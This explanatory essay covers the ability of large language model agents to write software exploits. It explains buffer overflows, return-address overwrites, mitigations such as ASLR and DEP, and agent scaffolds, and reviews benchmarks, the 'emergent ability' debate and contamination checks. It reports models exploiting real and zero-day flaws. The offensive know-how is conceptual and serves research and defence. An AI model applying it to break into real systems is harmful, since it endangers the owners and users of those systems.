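# Vulnerability exploitation as an emergent capability of large language models

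## What an exploit is and how a language model attempts one

Vulnerability exploitation means turning a flaw in software into a working attack. Attackers do it to break into computers, and defenders do it to learn which bugs are dangerous enough to fix first. For decades, a small number of specialists did this work slowly by hand. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to write text and code, can now do part of it if other software lets them run commands and see the results. Researchers have called this an emergent ability, which roughly means that stronger models have it, weaker models lack it, and nobody predicted it from the weaker models' scores.

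### From a flaw to an attack

The CVE Program, an international effort to catalogue vulnerabilities, defines a vulnerability in its *Terminology* as a flaw in software, firmware, hardware or a service that someone can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In other words, someone could use the flaw to make the software do what its designers meant to forbid.

Suppose a program asks for a name and sets aside memory for a hundred characters, but the programmer forgot to check the length. If somebody types five hundred characters, the program copies all of them, and the extra ones overwrite whatever is next in memory. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The missing check is the vulnerability, and it exists even if nobody ever types a long name.

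Programs keep some of their own records in the same stretch of memory as the user's data. One of these is the return address, which records where the program should continue after finishing its current piece of work. If the surplus characters are random, they overwrite the return address with nonsense, and the program crashes when it tries to continue from a location that does not exist. The long name is now a proof of concept, meaning an input that shows the flaw is real and reachable, but it is still only a nuisance. To get further, the attacker has to work out which of the surplus characters land on the return address and replace them with the location of instructions hidden in the name itself. The program then runs those instructions with all the permissions it already had. Only this last input is an exploit, because the earlier one had no real security effect.

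Most crashes can't be turned into working exploits. In *Automatic Exploit Generation* (2014), a Carnegie Mellon University team fed crude test inputs to the 1,168 programs in one directory of a standard Linux installation. This produced 756 crashes in about 13 minutes. The team traced them to 52 distinct bugs, five of which allowed an attacker to take control. Some overflows are harmless even in principle. In *AEG*, Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011) describe a program that copies a twelve-byte buffer into a ten-byte one. This is an error, but probably not an exploitable one, because modern compilers tend to round both buffers up to sixteen bytes.

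Language models also find it harder to exploit a flaw than to trigger it. *CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 tasks built on real vulnerabilities. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 working through the company's Codex software, produced an input that triggered the flaw in 88 tasks and a working exploit in 20. Anthropic's security researchers make the same distinction in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), where they write that a proof of concept indicates only that a bug is reproducible or reachable.

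Unlike the toy case, modern exploits seldom go from crash to control in one step. An attacker usually starts by gaining an exploit primitive, a limited but repeatable ability such as reading memory that should be out of reach. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes exploitation as moving from an initial flaw through stronger and stronger primitives to a concrete effect such as running the attacker's code.

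Mitigations are defences that make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. A stack canary is a secret value placed in front of the return address. An overflow has to overwrite the canary before it reaches the address, so the program can detect the change and stop. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) moves code and data to unpredictable locations, so the attacker no longer knows which address to write. Data execution prevention (DEP) stops the machine from running anything stored in writable memory. Any of the three would normally defeat the toy attack above, but attackers have found ways round all of them, for instance by reusing instructions already in the program.

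Not every exploit involves memory. In some web applications, text that a visitor types into a form reaches the database as a command. As with memory exploits, someone first shows that the database accepts the input as a command, and then makes it do something useful to an attacker.

### Known and unknown flaws

A zero-day vulnerability is one that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. Once they learn of it, they normally write a patch, a change to the software that removes the flaw. The flaw also gets an entry in the CVE catalogue, with a description and a unique identifier so that people can be sure they mean the same flaw. The description often leaves out how to exploit it.

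Once a patch is published, the flaw it fixes is called a one-day vulnerability, or N-day, for as long as some systems have not installed the patch. Those systems can be in more danger than before, because an attacker can compare the old version with the new one and work out the flaw from what changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that this used to be slow, specialised work, which gave defenders time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the patch that would have stopped it.

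Tests of language models differ considerably in how much of this information they give the model. Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, supplied the CVE description. Wang and colleagues supplied a description, the source code and an input that already triggers the flaw. Wijayadi and colleagues supplied only the compiled program from before and after the patch. A score of 20% therefore represents a different achievement in each setting.

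### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To attempt an exploit, it has to work as an agent, running in a loop. The model is given a task and writes an action, such as a command that starts the vulnerable program under a debugger (a tool for watching a program as it runs). Ordinary software runs the command and returns the output, perhaps a crash report, to the model as text. The model then writes the next action. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or reaches its limit on time, turns or text.

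These loops can be long. In the tests by Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex averaged 286 calls to the model and 283 tool uses per task, over a little more than two hours. One reply from the model can contain several commands, so tool uses can outnumber calls. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, averaged 116 calls and 131 tool uses. The number of calls is also a poor measure of elapsed time. One Codex run took half an hour with only 29 calls, and a single command to an analysis tool took almost eight minutes of that.

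The software around the model is the scaffold, which many authors call the "harness". Fang and colleagues divide their agent into the base model, the prompt, the agent framework and the tools, and all but the base model are scaffold. Their scaffold was only 91 lines of code and gave the model access to a web browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a code interpreter. For their Firefox and Windows tests, Xiao and colleagues gave the model only a text editor and a shell, where it types commands. Other scaffolds add a memory, retry automatically or divide work among several agents.

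The model uses its knowledge from training to interpret each result, write code, and decide what to try next or whether to give up. Its parameters do not change during an attempt, so it can use something it discovered earlier, such as that the program crashes on long names, only if the scaffold saves that text and includes it in the model's later input.

In practice, the model's contribution is hard to separate from the scaffold's, because a scaffold can change what looks like a trait of the model. Cheng and colleagues describe ExploitBench, a test by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley that gives every model the same scaffold and 300 turns. One variant inserts messages that urge a model to continue if it stops too early. A model that gives up easily may do better in that variant without being more skilled. Researchers call such efforts to get a model to show its best performance elicitation.

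A score therefore measures a model together with its scaffold. Wang and colleagues ran most models in the software recommended by the developer, so their results compare combinations of model and scaffold. ExploitBench has a common scaffold, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the models, though it may suit some models better than others. Apart from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, only one model reached full code execution on ExploitBench. It did so on 2 of 41 vulnerabilities, and only with a proprietary scaffold.

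### Counting successes

The same agent may fail at a task four times and succeed on the fifth, so researchers report two numbers. The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that worked. Pass@k is the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in k attempts. Fang and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, succeeded in 40% of its attempts to exploit 15 vulnerabilities. Its pass@5 was 86.7%, or 13 of the 15.

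If every attempt at every task had the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the relation would be simple:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.4 and k = 5, this comes to 92%. The real figure was lower because tasks differ in difficulty. Retrying helps a great deal on tasks the agent sometimes solves, but not on tasks it never solves. An agent that always solved six of the fifteen tasks and never solved the other nine would also succeed in 40% of its attempts, but its pass@5 would still be 40%.

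To estimate pass@k with less noise, researchers can average over every possible choice of k attempts from the ones they ran. For a task with n attempts and c successes the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random were all failures. Wijayadi and colleagues averaged in this way over three Codex runs on each of 20 tasks, and got exploit rates of 11.7%, 20% and 25% for one, two and three attempts. Working backwards from those figures, Codex exploited three of the tasks in one run out of three, two of them in two runs, and none in all three. Its ability on these tasks was real but unreliable, which the 25% alone would have hidden.

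Pass@k better reflects the danger when attackers have a private copy of a program, because they can retry freely and keep the one attempt that works. The success rate per attempt is more useful for estimating cost. A run cost Fang and colleagues $3.52 on average, so at a 40% success rate each exploit costs about $8.80. One model's pass@5 is not comparable to another's single-attempt rate. Wang and colleagues made one attempt per task, and they say that more attempts might improve their results.

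### Automation before language models

Programs that write exploits are older than language models. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues reported automatically generating exploits for five Microsoft programs from the patches in Windows Update. Three years later, Avgerinos and colleagues built AEG, the first end-to-end system for finding flaws and writing exploits for them.

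AEG treats exploitation as a problem in logic. An exploit is an input ε that satisfies

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true

Here Π_bug holds if the input makes the program do something unsafe, such as write outside its allotted space. Π_exploit holds if the attacker's instructions are in memory and the program jumps to them. The crashing name in the toy case satisfies Π_bug but not Π_exploit. To find an input that satisfies both, AEG runs the program with symbols in place of characters, collects the conditions that each route through the code imposes on those symbols, adds the conditions for taking control of the program, and passes all of these to a solver. AEG produced 16 exploits across 14 open-source projects, two of them for previously unknown flaws.

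The system needed the source code, and its builders did not try to defeat ASLR or DEP. A deeper difficulty is the number of routes through a program, which each branch can double and loops can make infinite. As of February 2013, according to *Automatic Exploit Generation*, such tools could handle buffer overflows in programs the size of common Linux utilities but could not handle Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader. Heelan, in *PhD Thesis*, describes similar limits for a solver-based method he developed in 2009, which works in some settings with few protections, such as cheap internet-connected devices.

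The high point of this line of work was the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA staged in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA's *CGC* page describes seven machines that spent nearly twelve hours finding and patching flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, and probing their opponents for weaknesses. DARPA (2016) announced the next morning that the top scorer was Mayhem, named after the Carnegie Mellon team's earlier tool. The organisers had simplified the task by running the programs on a purpose-built operating system. *(State of) The Art of War* (Shoshitaishvili, Wang and colleagues, 2016) notes that this system offered seven system calls (the requests a program can make of the system), while Linux has over three hundred. Even so, the machines proved vulnerabilities in only 20 of 82 challenges, according to a mailing-list message by the security researcher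 Chris Eagle, quoted in Stortz (2017). Most of the flaws were toy overflows, and in Eagle's opinion just one success involved real corruption of the heap, the memory that a program requests as it runs.

Wang and colleagues say the older methods depend on strong assumptions: a particular class of flaw, a fixed kind of primitive, or certain defences being switched off. Their own main experiment also had the mitigations off, so the contrast with language models is only partial. The main difference is the range of software that language models can attack. The 91-line agent of 2024 handled websites, container software and Python packages without a separate logical model for each, and the agents of 2026 have written exploits for browser engines and the Linux kernel.

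That breadth raises three questions. What does the ability consist of, if causing a crash and taking control are so different? Does it go beyond recalling exploits and write-ups from the model's training data? Did it appear suddenly, or did it grow gradually until the tests began to detect it?

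## Why the ability was called emergent

The claim goes back to two papers that a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published in February and April 2024. The group tested the same ten language models in both. GPT-4 broke into most of the targets, while nearly every other model failed on all of them. The April paper suggested that the ability might be an "emergent capability".

### The two experiments

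In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) set up 15 websites in an isolated sandbox where attacks would do no harm. Each site had its own vulnerability. The agent was told simply to hack the site, so it had to find the flaw as well as exploit it. It could control a browser, type commands in a terminal, run Python code and consult six public documents about web attacks. A long prompt encouraged it to be creative and to switch strategies when one failed. The researchers counted a site as solved if the agent reached a set goal, such as stealing private user data, within ten minutes in at least one of five attempts.

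GPT-4 solved 11 of the 15 sites. One attack, which extracted the structure of a database and then its contents, took 38 actions, not counting dead ends. GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, solved one site, and eight open models, which anyone can download and run, solved none. Fang and colleagues called this pattern a "scaling law" and cited the best-known paper on emergent abilities in support. The pairing is slightly odd, because a scaling law is a regular improvement that lets researchers predict the performance of larger models from smaller ones, while an emergent ability is one they could not have predicted that way.

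The group also removed parts of the scaffold to see which mattered. They kept the tools, because an agent can't interact with a website without them. When they removed either the documents or the detailed prompt, GPT-4 solved none of the hard sites and few of the medium ones. With both removed, its success rate fell to 13%, or 2 sites in 15, close to GPT-3.5's rate with the full scaffold. Testing GPT-4 only in this form would have shown little sign of a jump in ability.

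Most of the open models failed because they could not use the tools correctly, including Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. OpenChat 3.5 had only a tenth as many but could use the tools. It tried the right kind of attack in 25.3% of its runs, and in 80% of its runs on a site with a flaw in its file uploads. But it never adapted an attack to what the website sent back, so it scored zero like the others.

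In April, Fang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15 real vulnerabilities, this time telling the agent what each flaw was. GPT-4 exploited all but two. One was in a web application whose menus the agent could not navigate. The other had a detailed description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its prompt was in English.

| Model | Websites, pass@5 | Websites, per attempt | Real flaws, pass@5 | Real flaws, per attempt |
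|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.3% | 42.7% | 86.7% | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Each of eight open models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The group wrote cautiously that the results "suggest" an emergent capability and that "more investigation is required", citing Rylan Schaeffer and others, who argue that such jumps can be an artefact of how researchers score a test. In their conclusion, they mention only "the possibility of an emergent capability".

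### What "emergent" can mean

Researchers do not agree on what "emergent" means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the idea from nineteenth-century philosophy through physics to AI and finds that this disagreement causes much confusion. People who call exploitation emergent have used the word in at least three senses, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

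The April paper relied on a definition from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. When performance is plotted against the amount of computation used in training, the line for an emergent ability stays near the level of random guessing and then rises steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

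*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the formal definition does not include suddenness, although Wei and colleagues clearly intend it. Without that requirement, almost anything that large models do better would count as emergent. Suddenness is also the part that matters for safety. CSET gives the example of software exploitation, where a sudden ability to exploit critical vulnerabilities would be harder for people to handle than a predictable improvement.

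To show that exploitation is emergent in this sense, researchers would need to test a series of models that differ mainly in scale, all in the same scaffold. They would also need to show that a stronger model clearly beats a forecast based on the weaker ones.

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its researchers used the word differently, to mean a by-product. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities," write Carlini, Cheng and colleagues in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They say the model's skill at exploitation emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This sense is older than the definition by Wei and colleagues. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes emergent behaviour as "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".

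Calling the ability emergent because it was not explicitly trained is a much weaker claim than it may sound. CSET observes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this way, since its designers specify only a simple structure and a training method. Such an ability can also grow smoothly and predictably. If exploitation improves whenever coding does, forecasts of coding ability would help forecast exploitation. Carlini and colleagues also write that the capabilities "emerged very quickly", but that is a separate claim about speed, and the absence of explicit training is not evidence for it.

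The evidence for a by-product is in the training records, which show what text the model read and which tasks the company rewarded. Only Anthropic has those records, so for now outsiders have to take the company's word for it. A model that was not "explicitly" trained to write exploits could still have had relevant training, because public text includes many descriptions of old exploits, and learning to debug programs involves practising many of the steps that an exploit requires. A direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one without any security material, and compare how well they write exploits.

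In the study of complex systems, where the word comes from, emergence describes a whole that is hard to predict from its parts, such as the behaviour of an ant colony. Exploitation looks like a good candidate because a model can fail at it if it lacks any one of several skills. For example, one of the April tasks involved a timing flaw in online-shop software, and the agent had to explore the site, write a program that used what it had found, and then run it.

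To support this claim, researchers would have to measure the skills separately and show that models with only some of them fail. There is a hint of this in OpenChat 3.5, which could use tools and often picked the right attack, but could not adjust to feedback and never succeeded. However, this is only one model, and the researchers did not test each skill separately. An ability that needs several skills at once is also not necessarily unpredictable, since a model's overall success rate might be roughly estimated from its reliability at each step.

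Krakauer and colleagues want a stricter definition, which reserves the word "emergent" for cases where a network's internal organisation changes so that a new, simpler description is enough to predict what it does. Berti and colleagues turn this into questions an experiment could answer, such as whether a compact mechanism inside the network tracks the ability and whether interfering with that mechanism changes the behaviour. They note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have not been tested this way. The two Illinois papers measured only what the agents did, so they couldn't have met this standard either.

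### Did the 2024 results show a threshold?

GPT-4 was far better at these tasks than the other nine models. Emergence, as Wei and colleagues define it, is a stronger claim, and the experiment was poorly suited to testing it.

The main difficulty is that there was no curve of performance against model size. The ten models came from several companies and differed in training data, fine-tuning and skill with tools, as well as in size. Such differences can greatly change the size at which an ability appears. In Wei and colleagues' arithmetic example, performance jumps at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for Google's LaMDA. A chart that mixed the two families could therefore show a jump that neither has, or hide one that both have. The only series of known sizes in the Illinois tests was Llama 2, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and all three models scored zero. GPT-3.5 and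 GPT-4 come from the same company, but OpenAI has not published their sizes, and two points can't reveal a sudden bend because a straight line always fits them.

Some of the gap may also have come from differences in the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, rather than in hacking skill. In the April test, a GPT-4 run took in an average of 347,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) over about 24 actions, because the tools returned entire web pages and logs. The Llama 2 models could process only about 4,000 tokens at a time, while each action averaged roughly 14,000. Unless the scaffold shortened the pages and logs, these models could not have processed all of the text that GPT-4 did.

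Another problem is that a model can score zero and still have some ability. Each model had 75 runs, five on each of the 15 flaws. If the runs are independent, as the simple pass@k formula assumes, a model with success rate p fails all 75 with probability (1 − p)^75, which is 5% when p is about 3.9%. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, gives a similar figure. After n failures and no successes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n, which here is 3/75, or 4%. A model that succeeds once in 25 attempts has the ability, if only barely, and an attacker who can retry cheaply may find it useful.

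GPT-3.5's results show that this is a realistic worry. It succeeded in two of its 75 runs (2.7%) on the February websites. If its true success rate on the April flaws had been the same, it would have had about a 13% chance of failing all 75 runs. The drop between the two papers could easily be luck, although the April tasks may also have been harder for it.

The independence assumption is also doubtful, because a model that misunderstands a flaw in one of its five runs will probably do so again in the others. In the extreme case where repeat runs add no information, each model was effectively tested only 15 times. It could then have been able to exploit up to about 18% of such flaws and still have scored zero because the researchers happened to pick ones it couldn't exploit.

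However, nine models all scored zero, and it is unlikely that all of them just had bad luck. Together they failed all 675 attempts, which under the same independence assumption puts their average success rate below about 0.45%. One or two of them might have had a rate of a few per cent, but most must have been at or very near zero.

The scoring makes those zeros harder to interpret. Researchers judged by hand whether each April attempt had worked, with no partial credit. A model that could not operate the browser would have received the same score as one that was a single mistake away from a working exploit. The February data on OpenChat 3.5 show how much a score of zero can leave out. They also show why the April results could not support the kind of forecast that Wei and colleagues' definition depends on. If every weaker model scores zero, extrapolating from their results can only predict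 another zero, so any success looks like a surprise. A count of how often each model chose the right attack might have revealed a trend.

The size of the apparent jump also depends on the choice of flaws. Daniel Kang, who worked on both papers, later questioned whether tests of this kind were representative. His group then built a new test from vulnerabilities in a US government database, selecting them by date range, critical severity and open source code to avoid sampling bias. In *CVE-Bench*, a talk about the results, Kang (2025) said that GPT-4o could exploit up to about 15% of the 40 flaws when given information about them in advance. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that collects results on this test, gives 12.5% as the best original figure for that setting. GPT-4o was newer than the model that had scored 86.7%, but the flaws and agents also differed, so the lower figures do not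 show that the earlier result was wrong. They do suggest that the rise from nothing to almost 90% depended heavily on which 15 flaws the group had been able to reproduce and include.

### Was the answer a web search away?

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, objected to both papers. *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024) criticizes the February paper for having no baseline. Existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp, which do not use language models, can find and exploit the same kinds of flaw by trying large numbers of inputs. The group had also withheld its prompts and the details of its websites, so readers could not judge how difficult the sites were. This matters for the claim that exploitation combines several skills, because an agent may not have needed complicated reasoning to solve a site that a program can solve by brute force.

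The April paper did include two conventional tools, ZAP and Metasploit, and neither found any of the flaws. This only partly answers Rohlf. The researchers could not run the tools on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and did not include sqlmap or Burp in the comparison. By their own account, the two scanners cannot exploit vulnerabilities autonomously, which made them easy for GPT-4 to beat.

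In response to the April paper, Rohlf objected that public exploits for these flaws were easy to find with a web search. The agent could search the web, so it might have found a working exploit and copied it.

Fang and colleagues also had evidence that GPT-4 was not relying on memorised exploits alone. Eleven of the 15 flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised exploits for them, and it still solved nine. It solved all four of the older flaws too, but with so few flaws the difference means little.

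But a cutoff date limits only what a model learned in training, and this agent could read the web during the test. The 11 newer flaws became public between 31 January and 18 March 2024, and the paper appeared in April. Other people may well have posted instructions or example attacks by the time the agent ran. The paper does not report which runs used the search tool or what they found with it, and the group did not release its prompts. Success fell to 7% without the CVE description, but this could have happened whether the agent worked out the attacks itself or found them online, because the description explains the flaw and also supplies good search terms. Repeating the tests with search switched off would have distinguished between these explanations.

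I think Rohlf's objection counts strongly against the idea that GPT-4 devised these exploits by itself, but it doesn't explain the gap between the models.

The other nine models also had web search, but none turned what it found into a working attack. Even copying a public exploit requires recognising the right page, adapting the code to the target and noticing when it has failed. GPT-4 may have been better mainly at these tasks, which are useful to an attacker but different from working out an exploit from a description.

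Rohlf does not object to the word "emergent" itself. A few months later, *LLM Emergent Abilities and Weird Machines* (Rohlf, 2024), an essay comparing language models with exploited software, described emergent abilities as ones that nobody explicitly programmed and that arise from scale and from generalising over huge amounts of data. This is the by-product meaning, and GPT-4's skill with tools and search results would qualify under it. The April paper cited Wei and colleagues, whose definition requires a threshold. Some of the disagreement over whether GPT-4 had an emergent ability is therefore about what the word means.

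In more recent tests without internet access, models have gone well beyond what GPT-4 did in 2024. Xiao and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, working offline from newly released patches, wrote exploits for 8 of 21 Windows kernel flaws, all from after its training data ended. These exploits gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

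## Knowing about a flaw and exploiting it

Rohlf's objection to the 2024 results assumed that working exploits were already online and that GPT-4 only had to find them. That is true of some flaws, but many others have no published exploit, and a published one may fail on the particular copy of the program an attacker wants to break into.

### An exploit as a program

The security researcher Thomas Dullien presents a theory of exploitation that helps explain why in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017). He describes the program its designers intended as an ideal machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. The real software emulates this machine on an ordinary computer, whose memory can also take many states that correspond to nothing in the design, which Dullien calls weird states.

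A vulnerability is a way of pushing a program into a weird state. The program usually keeps running and applies its normal operations to memory whose contents no longer match what the code assumes. Each further input changes that memory in ways the designers never planned, so the attacker's inputs work like instructions for an accidental computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program that runs on the weird machine and breaks one of the original program's security rules.

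Dullien's example is a small server that stores passwords, each with a secret. Anyone who sends a password gets back its secret, and the server then deletes the pair. Nobody should be able to get a secret more easily than by guessing. He writes the server in two ways. One keeps the pairs in a row of memory cells and searches the whole row every time. The other is faster because each record also stores the location of the next one. He then imagines an attacker who can change one bit of memory, once, at any time.

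In the faster version, the attacker can steal a victim's secret by changing one bit of a stored location. The change makes the server start reading a record one cell too late and mistake a secret for a password. When the server deletes that record, it overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker sends that number and receives the victim's secret. Apart from the changed bit, every step is an ordinary request. In the slower version, Dullien proves that the same attacker gains almost nothing, because someone who can't change a bit could get the same results with at most 10,000 extra requests.

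Both versions implement the same design, so a description of what the server does would not reveal which one is exploitable. The attacker has to work out what each input does from the code and the exact contents of memory. As Dullien puts it, a vulnerability provides "an assembly language for a computer that has never been programmed before". (An assembly language is the set of basic instructions for a particular kind of processor.) With real software, compiling the same source code with different settings can change which data an overflow reaches, so attackers can use general knowledge to decide what to try but have to get the details from the build they are attacking.

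The argument is weaker for familiar targets. Dullien points out that attacking the same program repeatedly means programming closely related machines, and he expects pieces of earlier exploits to remain useful. A model that has read dozens of write-ups about one browser may have a similar advantage. The argument also applies mainly to memory corruption. Exploits for web applications often depend less on memory layout, so a published one is more likely to work unchanged.

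Even the simpler question of whether a known flaw affects a project depends on local details. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) collected 75 cases in which a software project used a library with a published vulnerability. Security experts spent about half an hour on each and found that only 22 of the projects (29.3%) were affected. In 38 cases the project never ran the vulnerable code. In the other 15 unaffected cases, the project's configuration or environment prevented exploitation, or the vulnerable code was missing.

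The AI agents in this test could look up the vulnerability online, but not whether it affected the project. GPT-5.5 judged this correctly in 89.3% of cases, while always answering "not affected" would have been correct in 70.7%. When GPT-5.5 also had to give the right reason, its accuracy fell to 78.2%. The agents did not have to write an exploit, so these results are evidence of how specific their answers are, not of the full skill of exploiting a vulnerability.

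### What knowledge tests measure

Tests of security knowledge mostly cover facts that apply to computers in general. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The cybersecurity part has 1,987 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026).

Li and colleagues warn that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the right sequence of steps. They think a low score is more informative, since a model without the knowledge probably can't help an attacker much. That assumption was safer for chatbots than it is for agents, which can search the web for what they don't know.

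Some of the test's questions require more than recall, such as reading source code or network packets, and it includes a few very simple exploit-writing tasks. In a sample of 128 questions, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) counted 20 that tested nothing dangerous, such as which command changes a file's permissions. Because a multiple-choice format alone does not determine what a question measures, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) classifies security questions by whether the answer requires analysing something, such as code or a log.

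If exploitation mostly required knowledge, models with higher knowledge scores should also do better on practical tasks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports results from both kinds of test. CyberMetric and SecEval test knowledge with multiple-choice questions, and Cybench tests practical skill with capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice target or solves another security puzzle to recover a hidden piece of text called the flag. Four models have scores on all three.

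| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that knowledge does not imply the ability to attack or defend. They do not calculate correlations, but their figures give +0.12 between CyberMetric and Cybench scores and −0.40 between SecEval and Cybench scores. Neither correlation is very informative with only four models. The CyberMetric scores are also within two points of each other, so they could hardly correspond to a threefold difference on Cybench even if knowledge were very important. Including much weaker models might produce a strong correlation, because they would probably do badly on every benchmark.

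The table supports the narrower claim that once models know the textbook material, their knowledge scores are of little use for predicting which of them can solve a challenge. The researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops alias0 and alias1, but the pattern is unfavorable to alias0, which has the best SecEval score and solves fewer than half as many challenges as alias1.

In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a more careful experiment. They extracted 1,996 pieces of technical knowledge from published solutions and turned each into two questions, one with four answer options and one with none. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 87.8% of the multiple-choice questions right, but only 50.7% of the open ones.

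Lucky guesses explain little of this gap. If GPT-4o guessed at random whenever it did not know an answer, it must have known about 84% of the answers. Strict marking may explain more, because the language model marking the open answers accepted only those that would have worked without changes. Five student players who tried a sample of the questions scored 63% with answer options and 33% without them, so people also find it easier to recognise a technique than to think of it.

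Solving actual challenges is harder still. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) gives GPT-4o's success rate as 19.5%. Ji and colleagues read logs from earlier tests and found agents that had the right idea but still failed. Some could not install a missing Python library or debug a complete script they had written. One agent realised that it had to factor a large number but ran out of time without trying the online databases of known factors.

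Some of these failures have more to do with the scaffold than with the model. When Ji and colleagues gave agents better tools and a way to look up relevant techniques, the agents solved 73 of 100 challenges, up from 39. The increase reflects both changes, so it does not show how much the extra knowledge contributed.

*Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) uses a language model to grade each attempt on several skills. Successful and failed attempts received nearly the same grades for understanding the vulnerability, but failed attempts received lower grades for exploitation method, efficiency and adaptability. This fits the idea that agents usually fail after they have understood the flaw, although a judge that can see that an attempt failed may grade its method lower for that reason.

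### Removing the description

Fang and colleagues separated finding a flaw from exploiting it by removing the CVE descriptions, which cut the number of flaws GPT-4 exploited from 13 of 15 (87%) to one (7%). Without the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right flaw in five cases (33.3%) but failed to exploit four of them.

These numbers are too small to show that knowing about a flaw is not enough to exploit it. A flaw counted as identified if GPT-4 named it in at least one of five runs, so GPT-4 may have had only one informed attempt at each of the five flaws it identified, compared with five when it was given the description. With descriptions, 40% of its attempts succeeded. At that rate, one attempt at each of five flaws would produce at most one exploit about a third of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have been as good at exploiting flaws it found itself as flaws it read about.

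Memory probably does not explain which flaws GPT-4 identified. Fang and colleagues report that it identified 55.6% of the flaws newer than its training data. That percentage matches five of the nine newer flaws that GPT-4 could exploit when given a description, but it can't be a share of all 11 newer flaws in the test. If the figure comes from those nine, all five flaws that GPT-4 identified were newer than its training data, and it identified none of the four older ones that it might have remembered.

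The results show more clearly that GPT-4 was bad at searching for flaws. It took an average of 21.3 actions without a description of the flaw and 24.3 with one, although looking for an unknown flaw should take much longer than attacking a known one. Fang and colleagues suspect that the limited context window was part of the reason, and suggest that a separate planning step would help.

### Checking for memorised answers

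A model can also do well on a test because its training data contain the answers, which researchers call contamination. *CTFusion* (2026) describes the simple check of telling the model not to use anything it remembers about the challenge. With that instruction, two models together solved 35 of 360 problems instead of 49. However, nobody can verify that a model obeyed the instruction, and the difference of 14 problems could be partly chance.

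Reading the logs is more reliable. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) covers 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges. The logs confirmed a real exploit for only 62–87% of the flags the agents recovered. The rest included flags the agents had remembered or looked up.

A stronger control uses only flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Both GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview exploited such flaws, but only Mythos Preview did so offline. The test needs newer flaws whenever a developer trains a new model on later data. It also rules out only memory of the particular flaw. A new browser flaw may resemble an old one so closely that the old technique works with small changes. However, few people would call it cheating when human experts reuse techniques in this way.

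Zero-days make a better test because there is no public description of the flaw for a model to remember or look up. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days during the company's tests. One was in a widely used database system, and Astra wrote an exploit for it that ran code with the permissions of the database server.

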